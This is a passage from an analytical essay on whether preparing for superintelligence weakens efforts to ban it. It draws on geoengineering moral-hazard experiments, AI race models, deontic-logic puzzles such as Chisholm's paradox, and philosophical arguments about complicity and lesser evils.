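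In the largest study, *Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement*, Merk and Wagner (2022) ran three experiments on about 340,000 Facebook users. They bought advertisements on the page of a big American environmental group and varied the message. In the first experiment, some users saw an advertisement presenting clean technology as part of a sensible climate policy, while others saw one presenting solar geoengineering the same way. If geoengineering had made people more or less supportive of the group's usual cause, the number who "liked" the page should have changed, but it mostly didn't. Only an advertisement that attacked geoengineering as an oil-industry excuse divided people by politics, and Merk and Wagner attribute that to reactions to the comparison message.

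The second experiment counted newsletter sign-ups, which take more effort than a like. Among liberals, 2.06% signed up after a message about cutting emissions, compared with 0.89% to 1.32% after messages that also mentioned solar geoengineering or carbon removal (taking carbon dioxide out of the air). Moderates showed a similar drop, while conservatives showed no significant change. When the third experiment repeated the messages and counted likes, the drop mostly disappeared, and one geoengineering message drew more likes from moderates than the message about cutting emissions.

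Merk and Wagner conclude that there is little sign of crowding out or of its opposite, which is a fair summary of the three experiments. Still, the sign-ups make the worry harder to dismiss. Some of the messages asked people to help with geoengineering instead of emissions, so lower interest after those messages proves little. But sign-ups also fell when the message warned readers not to let geoengineering distract them and asked for help with cutting emissions. Crowding out could explain that drop, but so could the length of those messages, which were roughly twice as long. Merk and Wagner also admit that an experiment on Facebook is limited evidence of what people do elsewhere.

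Smaller studies had produced mixed results, and Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, suspected that the studies' methods were partly responsible. Some researchers had told participants that the study was about climate, and some had relied on what people said they would do. Others couldn't separate the effect of reading about geoengineering from the effect of thinking about climate change. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo recruited 2,500 Americans for a study of "current topics" and kept the 2,284 who passed its attention and comprehension checks. One group read about solar geoengineering, another about ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and a third about racism. All three groups also read texts on other subjects. Participants could then give up to 30 pence they had earned in the study to a charity, and click on links to real petitions.

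The groups behaved almost identically. The climate charity received donations from 15.4% of those who had read about geoengineering, 14.3% of those who had read about emissions and 14.8% of those who had read about racism. Clicks on the climate petition were equally close, and the small differences in support for a carbon tax and in plans to cut emissions were not statistically significant either.

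Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo then tested how large an effect their data could exclude, and found that any change in the share of donors was smaller than 5 percentage points. Since only about 15% gave to the climate charity in the first place, a fall of nearly 5 points would mean losing almost a third of the donors. The official can compare this with her own break-even test. If wage insurance removed a third of prevention's effect, the chance of mass job loss would be 16% instead of 14%, and the expected total with both measures would be 15.6, which is still better than 17 for prevention alone.

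People sometimes work together to prevent things, though, and how hard each person works may depend on what they expect others to do. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, tested this with a game for 120 students in groups of three. In each round, players received 100 units of money and decided how much to spend on protecting the whole group from a disaster. In half of the sessions, players also got a second chance from the sixth round on. After seeing how much protection the group had bought, any player could deploy geoengineering at no cost, and the highest level anyone chose applied to the whole group.

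Before geoengineering became available, the two groups of players spent about the same on prevention, averaging 47.7 and 48.1 units. Afterwards, the players without geoengineering spent 32.6 and those with it spent 41.0, so having the option led players to spend more on prevention than they would have without it.

The likely reason for this result limits how far it applies to AI planning. Too much geoengineering also cost players money, and groups ended up with about 25% more than was best for them, usually because one player wanted more than the others. Cherry and colleagues suggest that players bought more protection so that others would have less reason to overuse geoengineering. The players may therefore have been avoiding a remedy they disliked. Few workers would campaign against automation because they dreaded receiving wage insurance, but they might if the government's plan for an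 AI emergency were to shut down the internet. Unpleasant preparations may therefore be the least likely to reduce efforts at prevention.

In another group game, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022), in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, cast some players as citizens and others as policymakers. According to Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, the citizens did not reduce their efforts when geoengineering was available, but the policymakers to some extent expected them to. As the study's title indicates, this mistaken expectation undermined mitigation. Similarly, an official who wrongly assumes that the public will relax about AI once a plan exists may withhold a useful plan, or give up on a ban that people would have supported.

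In the newest of these studies, *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025), Antoan, Chiang and colleagues gave balanced information about solar geoengineering to some of 2,509 Americans and found no average change in support for cutting emissions. Support may even have risen among people who had been less keen. The information also tended to make climate change look like a daunting problem that nobody could solve without cutting emissions. The researchers conclude that worries about moral hazard shouldn't discourage research, provided that the public hears realistic messages.

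Olaf Corry objected on a geoengineering mailing list that this was a huge leap, because it assumes that public opinion decides how much a country cuts its emissions. He pointed out that polls already show most Americans favour faster cuts, but the cuts haven't followed. Geoengineering could affect policy in other ways that no survey of ordinary citizens would detect, for instance by giving fossil-fuel companies an argument for delay or making politicians more relaxed about missing a target. Douglas MacMartin agreed in reply that polls are a poor guide to government policy. But he doubted that people would take geoengineering as permission to stop cutting emissions, any more than drivers run red lights because their cars have airbags.

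Corry's objection is even stronger for AI. A householder can burn less gas, but hardly anyone outside a few companies and governments can do much to prevent superintelligence. If preparation crowds out a ban, it will probably happen in a budget meeting, or when a minister tells a foreign counterpart that his country is ready for superintelligence and needn't sign a ban. The experiments are good evidence that a leaflet about preparedness won't turn the public against prevention, but weak evidence about how preparation would affect ministers' decisions.

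A minister who makes the plan himself may be more like the people Shin and Milkman (2016) studied in *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*. The researchers promised participants a reward, such as a free snack, if they did well at unscrambling sentences. Some first had to think of other ways to get free food that day in case they missed the reward. Those participants did worse at the task, apparently because they wanted the reward less. People who think superintelligence could cause extinction are unlikely to lose interest in preventing it so easily. The finding is more worrying for an official who works on the backup plan every day and on the ban only occasionally.

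### Whether developers take more risk

Whether preparation tempts AI companies to be reckless depends partly on whose losses it reduces. Wage insurance, for example, protects workers, and it saves a company money only if the company would otherwise have paid for the damage through compensation, lost customers or a political backlash. Backlash may matter most, because a firm that replaces half its staff will face less anger if the state supports the workers who lost their jobs.

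*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) helps show how large the temptation is, although its model is about the price of computing power, not preparation. Developers in the model race for a prize worth 1 and split their computing power between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster. A disaster destroys the prize, and each developer also loses an amount *d*. The paper's formula implies that avoiding a disaster is worth *q* + *d* to a developer with a chance *q* of winning.

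When two developers are evenly matched, *q* is 0.5. If each would lose 1 in a disaster, avoiding it is worth 1.5 to each. If the government's preparations cut the developers' own losses to 0.6, avoiding the disaster is worth only 1.1, and they have about a quarter less reason to pay for safety. If the preparations cut only the public's losses, the developers have as much reason to pay for safety as before. The official can therefore limit this temptation by protecting people without protecting companies from claims for damages.

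The closest thing to an experimental test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026), which paired 338 online participants as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The game ended at random after at least five rounds, and the player who was ahead won a prize. But a winner who had played unsafely might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

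Lowering that maximum is roughly what protection does for a reckless company. If moral hazard were strong, players facing 60% should have taken more risks than players facing 90%. The two groups chose unsafe development about equally often, so the researchers' main preregistered prediction failed. Their prediction that people more willing to take risks would play less safely also failed. Players in the 10% group, which Fernández Domingos and Han added later, chose unsafe development more often, but after the first round the difference was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for how the race was going.

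The rival's behaviour mattered more. In one version of the analysis, players who were level and had just played safely had nearly double the odds of playing unsafely next if their rival had made an unsafe move. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need a fresh test, and the players risked small sums, not a catastrophe for everyone. Still, the results suggest that an official should worry less about measures that cushion the consequences of risky AI, such as wage insurance, than about measures that make a rival feel it is losing, such as a crash programme to build AGI first, which might alarm Beijing.

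Theorists disagree about whether fear of catastrophe restrains the companies at all. If it doesn't, preparation has no restraint to weaken. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) models a race in which a disaster would hit every competitor alike, whoever caused it. When a company compares deploying its system with waiting, the disaster cancels out, so only the prize affects its decision. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which companies deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

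An invented example shows how much depends on one assumption. A company can gain 50 by deploying first. Deploying carries a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost the company 1,000, or 600 if the world has prepared. The table gives the company's expected result.

| What waiting does | Unprepared: deploy | Unprepared: wait | Prepared: deploy | Prepared: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since a rival will deploy anyway (chance stays at 10%) | −50 | −100 | −10 | −60 |
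| Lowers the chance of disaster to 4% | −50 | −40 | −10 | −24 |

In the first row, the company deploys whether or not the world has prepared, as Tan's argument implies. Preparation therefore reduces the harm from the disaster without making it more likely. In the second row, the company waits if the world is unprepared, because waiting loses less, but preparation removes that reason to wait, so the company deploys.

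Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two competitors can agree to be careful if they expect a disaster to hurt them more than being first would help them. Preparation could upset that agreement by making the disaster less harmful. The models differ because Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins, whereas in Tan's the rival is already accelerating. Tan also assumes that whoever comes second gets next to nothing, which may be too pessimistic for companies that sell similar products to many of the same customers. If he is right about today's race, though, the official can prepare without worrying much that she is making the leaders bolder, but she also can't count on their fear of disaster to slow them down.

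Developers may also respond to better safety by going faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the benefit this would cancel. The model covers three companies in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If safety research became a quarter more productive and nobody changed speed, the chance would fall to 63%. In the model, however, the companies respond by moving computing power into capabilities research, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit.

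That is still a clear improvement for somebody who opposes a catastrophe. But for somebody who opposes superintelligence itself, safety research is a way of preparing for the outcome she opposes, and Gan's formula implies that the faster race brings the most capable systems about a month earlier. If she objects mainly to the danger, reducing the risk from 75% to 66% is worth losing a month. If she wanted the time to pass a ban, or thinks that nobody should build superintelligence even safely, the month is a real loss. All these figures describe an illustrative case, and Gan fitted the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed.

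Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. It commits them to internal safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, the accord can make development safer but can't slow the race. Even if the companies raised safety's share of their computing power from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. It would fall to 4% if a rule binding all three companies in the model also limited their speed. If just one company slowed almost to a stop, its rivals would slow only partly, and the chance would be 57%.

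The official should be more suspicious of preparation that gives developers resources. A government might give every developer cheap computing power so that the country will be ready for AGI. In Jensen and colleagues' model, whether this makes a disaster more likely depends on how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. Suppose a developer gets four times as much computing power and keeps the same split between safety and performance. With the rates of return in one of their examples, performance doubles, and the extra safety work would by itself double the odds of avoiding disaster. But if doubling performance also makes safety four times as hard to achieve, the odds would be halved. Odds of four to one, an 80% chance of safety, would fall to two to one, or 67%.

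In general, cheaper computing power reduces safety in the model when θ is greater than α/β. θ measures how quickly safety gets harder as performance rises, α measures how well safety responds to extra computing power, and β measures how well performance responds to it. Nobody knows these values for superintelligence.

A subsidy for one favoured company can also be worse than no subsidy. In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues examine, a modest subsidy makes a disaster more likely, and a subsidy for a company only somewhat more careful than its rivals can do the same. A very large subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the company gets so far ahead that it can spend heavily on safety. An official who opposes only a disaster might like that result, but one who opposes superintelligence itself would have funded the outcome they oppose.

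Preparation can also let developers leave safety to the people who use their products. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and specialists who adapt it, as a hospital supplier might. Weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists can make the final product less safe than no rules at all. Stronger rules for both can improve safety and leave both better off. This gives the official a reason not to put all the duties on the hospitals, but the model is about regulation, so it doesn't show that training hospitals to cope with faulty AI would make developers careless.

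### Whether talk of preparation makes the outcome seem settled

Critics at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and in the magazine Noema have objected to people talking about AI as if its future were already decided. They worry that if people believe superintelligence is coming whatever they do, they will argue about how to adapt and stop asking whether anyone should build it. Fisher and Severini have the same worry about the competitors racing to build AGI.

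Preparing for an outcome can make it more likely without changing anybody's mind about whether it is good. Suppose ten governments would all like to ban superintelligence, but each will sign a treaty only if it expects at least seven of the others to sign. At first each expects the rest to sign, so they all would. Then several of them publish plans for living with superintelligence, and the others take this to mean that those governments have given up on the treaty. Each government now expects fewer than seven others to sign, so none does. They all still want the ban, and those that published plans can point to the failed treaty as proof that they were right to prepare.

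The policymakers Andrews and colleagues studied were similarly wrong about other people, which is some reason to take this possibility seriously. But no one seems to have measured whether publishing a plan for superintelligence makes a ban look less achievable. The effect may well depend on whether other governments read "we are preparing in case the ban fails" or "we are preparing for the age of superintelligence".

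Critics have more reason to be suspicious when the people urging society to prepare for advanced AI are also building it. In April 2026, OpenAI published a policy paper urging such preparation while working as fast as its rivals to develop the technology. The company would benefit from this preparation in ways that most people wouldn't. If taxpayers fund support for people who lose their jobs to AI, AI companies may not have to. People who feel looked after may also be less likely to demand a ban. And once people are debating how to share the gains from AI, they are no longer debating whether the company should build it.

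The advice may still be right. A chemical company that tells its neighbours to keep gas masks may be right about the masks, and it knows better than they do what is in the tanks. The neighbours should buy the masks if they work, but also ask why the tanks have to be there and who is paying. The official can likewise judge wage insurance by what it would do for workers, even if an AI company suggested it, and notice whether the company is equally keen on measures that would restrain it or cost it money. The White House accord is not encouraging on this point, since OpenAI and the other signatories accepted audits but no limit on how fast they develop AI.

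Warning of an outcome can also make people resist it. People who want a ban on superintelligence often argue that it could arrive soon, and few legislators would spend time on a bill like Sobel's if they thought the technology was a fantasy. The geoengineering studies offer some support for this. Antoan and colleagues found that reading about geoengineering tended to make people think climate change was more serious, and Cherry and colleagues suggest that geoengineering might act as a "clarion call" for cutting emissions. A government that publishes a plan for mass job loss may likewise alarm people who had never considered the possibility. Alarm can lead a legislature to pass a ban, but it can also persuade a president that his country has to build superintelligence first.

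Planning can also uncover previously unstated reasons to prevent an outcome. For example, Mengesha and colleagues found that none of the responses they rated was decisive once somebody was winning the AGI race, and players in RAND's economic games doubted that retraining could keep pace with job losses. An opponent of superintelligence could cite either finding instead of relying on a general sense that governments aren't ready.

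This works only if the planners are free to report that a plan fails. A department that has to produce a response for every scenario will produce one even when its staff privately expect it to be useless, and ministers will then read that the country is prepared. If the official takes the job, she should insist on being able to write "we found nothing that would work" and on sending that page to the people deciding about the ban.

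## Whether preparing for a wrong makes one party to it

Suppose the official finds a worthwhile measure that doesn't make superintelligence more likely. Some of her colleagues still refuse to work on it. They think nobody should build superintelligence, and that a government that plans for it becomes a party to building it. Their objection is the moral half of step 5, which forecasts can't settle.

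The crudest version of their complaint is that the official contradicts herself. She says nobody should build superintelligence, then says what the government should do if somebody does.

### Duties that depend on a wrong

You shouldn't hurt your friend, but if you have, you should apologise. Philosophers call the second duty a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only if someone has broken another one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of a library whose readers ought to return books on time and must pay a fine if they don't. The fine doesn't imply that the library approves of late returns.

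These pairs of duties seem consistent, but logicians have found them hard to express in formal logic. Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with four sentences about a man called Jones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* puts them into symbols much as follows. O means "it ought to be that", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". The letter g stands for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming".

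| Sentence | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go and help his neighbours | O(g) |
| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming | O(g → t) |
| If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming | ¬g → O(¬t) |
| He doesn't go | ¬g |

All four could easily be true together. But in standard deontic logic, the simplest formal system for reasoning about duties, they produce a contradiction:

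1. The first two sentences give O(t). If g ought to be the case, and it ought to be that g brings t with it, then t ought to be the case.
2. The last two give O(¬t), by ordinary "if … then" reasoning.
3. The system has an axiom, ¬(O(A) ∧ O(¬A)), which means that nothing can be both required and forbidden. Jones's phone call is now both.

The quick repairs don't work. If logicians drop the axiom, a single clash of duties makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. If they instead rewrite the third sentence as O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from the first sentence alone, as does O(¬g → b) for any b, including "Jones burns the neighbours' house down". A planner who used this version would have to treat every response to a failed ban as required, however stupid.

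A better repair is to treat the conditional duty as a single unit. O(B/A) means that B is obligatory, if possible, wherever A is a settled fact. Jones's two conditional duties become O(t/g) and O(¬t/¬g). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a system by the logicians Carmo and Jones in which the duty not to phone takes effect once it is settled that the Jones in the example isn't going. Ideally he would go and phone ahead, but as things stand he ought not to phone. These statements don't conflict.

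Logicians still argue about how to represent Jones's duties, but hardly any of them think that the four sentences actually conflict. *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts* (2014) explains that the puzzle has no definitive solution because it is really several problems. *On Chisholm's paradox* draws the practical lesson that people's duties depend on the best world they can reach from this one, which may be far from perfect.

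James Forrester's "gentle murder" puzzle (1984) comes closer to what the official's colleagues suspect. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. He does murder Jones, so he ought to murder him gently. Since nobody can murder gently without murdering, and in standard deontic logic anything that a required act entails is also required, it follows that Smith ought to murder Jones.

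The same argument can be made about AI. If a company builds superintelligence, it ought to build it with an off switch. The company does build it, so it ought to build it with an off switch, and therefore it ought to build it. If this argument were sound, every safety standard would be an endorsement of the activity it covers. On Carmo and Jones's view, a settled fact triggers duties only about what is still open, which suggests where the argument fails. Once it is settled that Smith will commit the murder, he can still choose how much pain to cause but not whether to murder, so he can't have acquired a duty to murder.

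So the official doesn't contradict herself, but she doesn't yet have a reason to prepare. A conditional duty applies once the condition is met, and preparation comes before that. In the Internet Encyclopedia's main example, you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you always see her on Saturday. If you break the promise, you ought to apologise on Saturday, but it doesn't follow that you should write the apology on Monday. That would follow only if you were fairly likely to miss Friday and the apology took days to write. These two conditions correspond to the probability threshold and the lead time that the official has already had to estimate.

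It also matters why you expect to miss Friday. Writing the apology early is considerate if the trains may be on strike, but if you have already decided to stay in bed, your friend would rather you tried to come.

### The "arm the future" argument

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has examined the most developed argument of this kind, which comes from climate policy. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, proposed research into solar geoengineering with sulphate particles in the stratosphere, because he had little hope that countries would cut their emissions. In *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010), Gardiner sets out the reasoning in nine steps, roughly these:

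1. Cutting emissions is by far the best response to climate change.
2. Countries have made little progress on it in about fifteen years.
3. There is little reason to expect that to change soon.
4. If it doesn't, people may one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering, probably fifty or more years from now.
5. Both are bad.
6. Geoengineering is less bad.
7. So if people have to choose, they should choose geoengineering.
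8. They won't be able to unless scientists start serious research soon.
9. So scientists should start now.

Steps 4 to 7 are a lesser-evil argument, which justifies a bad option on the ground that all the available alternatives are worse. Step 8 adds the lead time. If "cutting emissions" is replaced with "a ban", the argument looks a lot like the minister's case for a superintelligence plan.

An important difference between the two cases is that geoengineering is itself one of the evils. It could cause drought in some regions, and stopping it suddenly would make the planet warm very fast. Wage insurance and a plan for keeping hospitals open do no comparable harm. A few of the official's measures, such as emergency powers or shutting down the internet, do resemble geoengineering. Doubts about whether people may ever choose a lesser evil apply only to those few, but doubts about how the emergency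 arose apply to everything she might prepare.

Gardiner objects first that the choice may not be between two evils. Someone who sees a child drowning in a pond should pull him out before asking questions, but someone who only expects a child to fall in one day has time to build a wall. Crutzen concedes that the emergency hasn't happened yet, so other options remain, and Gardiner suggests a crash programme to produce very cheap clean energy, a reserve of solar panels for emergency use, or an international programme for climate refugees. The official can likewise ask why her minister has offered her only superintelligence with a plan or superintelligence without one. This is a good objection to people who want the backup instead of the alternatives, but a weaker one to those who want both, since a town can build a wall around the pond and also keep a rope beside it.

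Gardiner's second objection is that the argument obscures who is at fault. The "we" who fail to cut emissions are the present generation, mostly in rich countries, while the "we" who may have to choose geoengineering are people who come later. Gardiner distinguishes preparing for an emergency from preparing for one that your own wrongdoing will cause. A philosophy course handout, *Geoengineering*, illustrates this with a man whose toilet drains into his neighbour's house. He doesn't intend to fix the plumbing, but he has developed a lemon-scented spray for the neighbour to use when the sewage is knee-deep.

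Few people would say the man has done his duty. Throwing the spray away would not help the neighbour either. Gardiner concludes that people who cause such an emergency owe the victims much more than a backup, including compensation, help finding better options, and perhaps a willingness to run some of the risks themselves. They owe even more if they let the crisis develop partly because they knew others would have a way out.

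Third, the argument is convenient for the people who make it. Research requires little sacrifice from the present generation and lets it keep its habits. Gardiner calls the danger moral corruption, meaning the bending of moral argument to serve one's own ends. He also finds it odd that a generation would refuse every harder duty and then claim to feel bound by the easiest one. And he asks why anyone should expect a modest research programme to turn out well if politics is too hopeless for emissions cuts, compensation or reform.

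A convenient argument can still be sound, like the chemical company's advice about gas masks, but the official should notice which measures her government is keen on. If it adopts the plan for superintelligence within a month but has been considering a ban for three years without acting, that suggests ministers like the plan partly because it is convenient.

Gardiner also worries that big projects, once started, tend to get finished, because people want to justify what they have spent and the new institutions promote their own work. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, by a former supporter of the research, describes startups that claim to be developing the technology and new groups that lobby for research into it. That fits Gardiner's prediction, though it might have happened simply because the world kept getting warmer.

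### Whether some plans are unthinkable

Some people feel that even considering certain options is shameful. Gardiner takes this idea from Bernard Williams, who wrote of alternatives that a decent person would not entertain, and he illustrates it with what he calls the Survival Argument. The argument is that if climate change plunges the world into chaos, your family may have to fight or starve. Fighting is less bad, and families that haven't prepared will fight badly. The conclusion is that you should take your children out of school now and train them for combat in a fortified camp.

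Most people would agree with Gardiner that this evades responsibility. But the example is persuasive largely because the family gives up so much. If the parents kept two weeks of water in the garage, went on voting for emissions cuts and left the children in school, nobody would accuse them of evading responsibility. The Survival Argument is a good reason to limit how much effort a country puts into living with the outcome, but not to refuse to think about it.

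In *Picking Our Poison*, Freiman (2022) rejects the appeal to the unthinkable because people need to know what they risk by not geoengineering. He argues that if people are forced to choose between a climate catastrophe and less harmful geoengineering, they ought to geoengineer. That is hard to deny, but it covers only step 7. Gardiner's best objections concern whether anyone will be forced to choose, and who forced the choice on them, so he could accept Freiman's conditional claim and still reject step 9.

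Freiman answers the charge of shared guilt more directly, and sees nothing blameworthy in someone who campaigns for better policies, foresees that the campaign will fail, and researches geoengineering in case it does. The official is in the same position if she argues for a ban but writes the plan because she expects to lose.

Gardiner illustrates a further worry with *Sophie's Choice*, William Styron's novel about a mother whom the Nazis force to choose which of her two children to save. Perhaps she made the best choice available, but it still marred her life. If justified choices can do that, then forcing other people to make such a choice is an especially serious wrong. Preston (2011), in *Re-Thinking the Unthinkable*, doubts that geoengineering would add much to this moral damage. Freiman quotes him as saying that the damage was done when people failed to cut emissions, and that geoengineering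 might even be an attempt to make amends.

In *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument*, Svoboda (2015) gives three reasons to doubt the stronger claim that a climate emergency would be a genuine moral dilemma, in which every option is wrong.

Svoboda's first reason is the principle that "ought" implies "can". If every option is wrong, people have a duty to avoid wrongdoing but can't fulfil it. One might make an exception for people who created their own dilemma, like someone who promises to watch a film with George and go for a walk with Terrence at the same hour. Svoboda's second reason is that this exception applies only when the agent facing the dilemma also created it. A later generation would not have caused its climate emergency, nor would a small island state that had emitted hardly anything. His third reason is practical. If every option is wrong, people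 can't use moral theory to choose between them, even when one would hurt far fewer people.

Svoboda prefers another idea from Williams, agent-regret. A driver who kills a child through no fault of his own should feel a regret that a bystander wouldn't. Svoboda contrasts a Satisfied Geoengineer, who picks the best option and thinks no more about it, with a Tentative one, who makes the same decision but holds that people ought to have cut emissions and that geoengineering may do serious harm. A person can act rightly and still regret both the harm and the failures that made the act necessary.

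His second reason is weaker for AI than for the climate. The people who might have to geoengineer would be acting decades after those who failed to cut emissions. But if Kokotajlo's median date of 2030 is about right, some of the ministers who decline to ban superintelligence will still be in office when it arrives, so they couldn't say that somebody else created their dilemma.

The third reason still applies fully, however. Even a government that is wholly to blame for an emergency has to decide which hospitals to protect first, and the patients aren't to blame. If the official's colleagues refuse to plan because they want to avoid complicity, the patients are the ones harmed.

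### Planning around one's own failure

In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But he knows that if he accepts, he will put the review off and never write it, which is the worst result. If he declines, the editor will find someone slightly less qualified who will write it.

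Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him and nothing but himself prevents him from writing the review. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think he ought to decline, because he would not actually write the review if he accepted. Following the possibilist's advice would leave the book without a review, but actualism seems to excuse him because he is lazy, and a lazier man would have even fewer duties.

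Jackson and Pargetter reply that he still ought to accept and write, and that he does wrong by not doing so. They deny only that he therefore ought to accept. They reject the rule that whatever a required act entails is also required, which is the same rule that caused the trouble about gentle murder.

Whether he should accept can depend on how likely he thinks he is to finish. Suppose a review by the professor is worth 10, one by the other reviewer 6, and no review 0. If he thinks he has a 30% chance of finishing, accepting is worth 3 on average, so he should decline. He should accept once the chance passes 60%. But his chance of finishing depends partly on what he does. He could start on the book tonight, or give the editor permission to reassign it in a month. Some philosophers hold a middle view, on which what he should do depends on what he can make sure of now.

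The countries that could jointly ban superintelligence are in a position like the professor's. Their best option may be to agree on a ban and enforce it, but they may also have good evidence that they won't. A strict possibilist would tell them to plan for the ban and ignore that evidence, which is bad advice when people who had no say in the decision will suffer if the ban fails. Unlike the professor, who must accept or decline, governments can negotiate a ban and prepare for its failure at the same time. They have to choose only where the two compete for money or attention.

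A group may plan for its own expected failure to do its duty, but it still has that duty, and it can't use its forecast as an excuse. When a government with the votes to pass a ban says that a ban is unlikely, it is partly stating its own intentions.

A bystander's prediction is different. Carmo and Jones's logic distinguishes facts that are settled given what the people concerned have decided from facts that would be settled whatever they decided. For a small country with no AI industry, the pace of the leading American companies is close to the second kind. For the US government, that pace is at most settled in the first sense, because Congress could change it.

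The official is to some extent a bystander, even if she works in Washington, because she can't pass a law. Her duty is to give honest advice about the ban and to write the plan well. If ministers then drop the ban because they have her plan, that is what Gardiner calls calculated moral failure, and the fault is theirs. She would share the fault if she had foreseen this and written the plan to make dropping the ban look safe.

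### Helping to build it because others will

So far the official has prepared for something other people do. Many people in AI face a harder case, because their supposed way to reduce the harm is to build the technology themselves.

Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man points out that the work will continue without George, and that the person who would otherwise get the job has no scruples and would advance the research faster. If only results count, George should obviously accept, since his family gains and the weapons come more slowly. Williams doubted that this was right. He thought that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do, and that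 a person's deepest commitments are not just another consideration to weigh against a salary.

If George took the job, he would be making chemical weapons, though more slowly than someone else would. He would be preparing for them if he worked on antidotes in a hospital laboratory instead.

The antidote chemist contributes nothing to the weapons and doesn't share the aim of the people who make them. George, at the weapons laboratory, would contribute without sharing the aim. Catholic moral theologians call this material cooperation and allow it for a serious enough reason. If the helper shares the aim, they call it formal cooperation and don't allow it. The philosopher Christopher Kutz takes a stricter view in *Complicity* (2000), arguing that people who knowingly join in a collective wrong share responsibility for it even if their own part makes no difference, as with a single bomber crew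 among the hundreds that burned Dresden. If he is right, George would share responsibility for the weapons even if they would have been made without him.

The official's hospital plan and wage insurance don't contribute to superintelligence or have the same aim as its builders. Buying the companies' models for the army, as Mitre recommends, does contribute, because it gives the companies revenue. A safety researcher's job at a leading AI company is somewhere in between. Gan finds that better safety research lets companies race a little faster, which is one reason opponents of superintelligence disagree about such jobs.

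Leaders of AI companies apply the older chemist's argument to themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. The argument holds only if others will build AGI whatever we do, our building it replaces their effort instead of adding to it, and our version is better.

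Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum test this for states. They define racing as developing AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else, and they ask whether it serves a country's own interests. They think the same arguments also undermine the moral case for racing. They start with the payoffs that supporters of a race seem to assume, and revise them in stages. The table shows what one of two rivals gets.

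| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What supporters of racing assume | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they admit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but in the last row, each does best by holding back if the other also holds back.

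They give several reasons for the second stage. Misaligned AI is only one of the catastrophes they consider. A rival might start a war to stop the leader from winning, and people might gradually hand over power to AI systems that do exactly what their users ask. Getting AI to do what people intend wouldn't prevent either. Much safety research also consists of finding out when a system is too dangerous to develop further, which is of little use to a country committed to not stopping. For the third stage, they argue that dominance may require a very large lead, which a rival could erase by stealing the model or sabotaging a data centre.

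Even in the last row, a country that is sure its rival will race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so the dispute depends on how likely the rival is to race. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, but taken literally, they make racing the better bet whenever that chance is above two in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They think that certainty is unrealistic, because a country that races gives its rival a reason to race, and one that holds back can offer a deal whose terms each side can check. If they are right, "others will build it anyway" is partly a prediction about how others will respond to the speaker.

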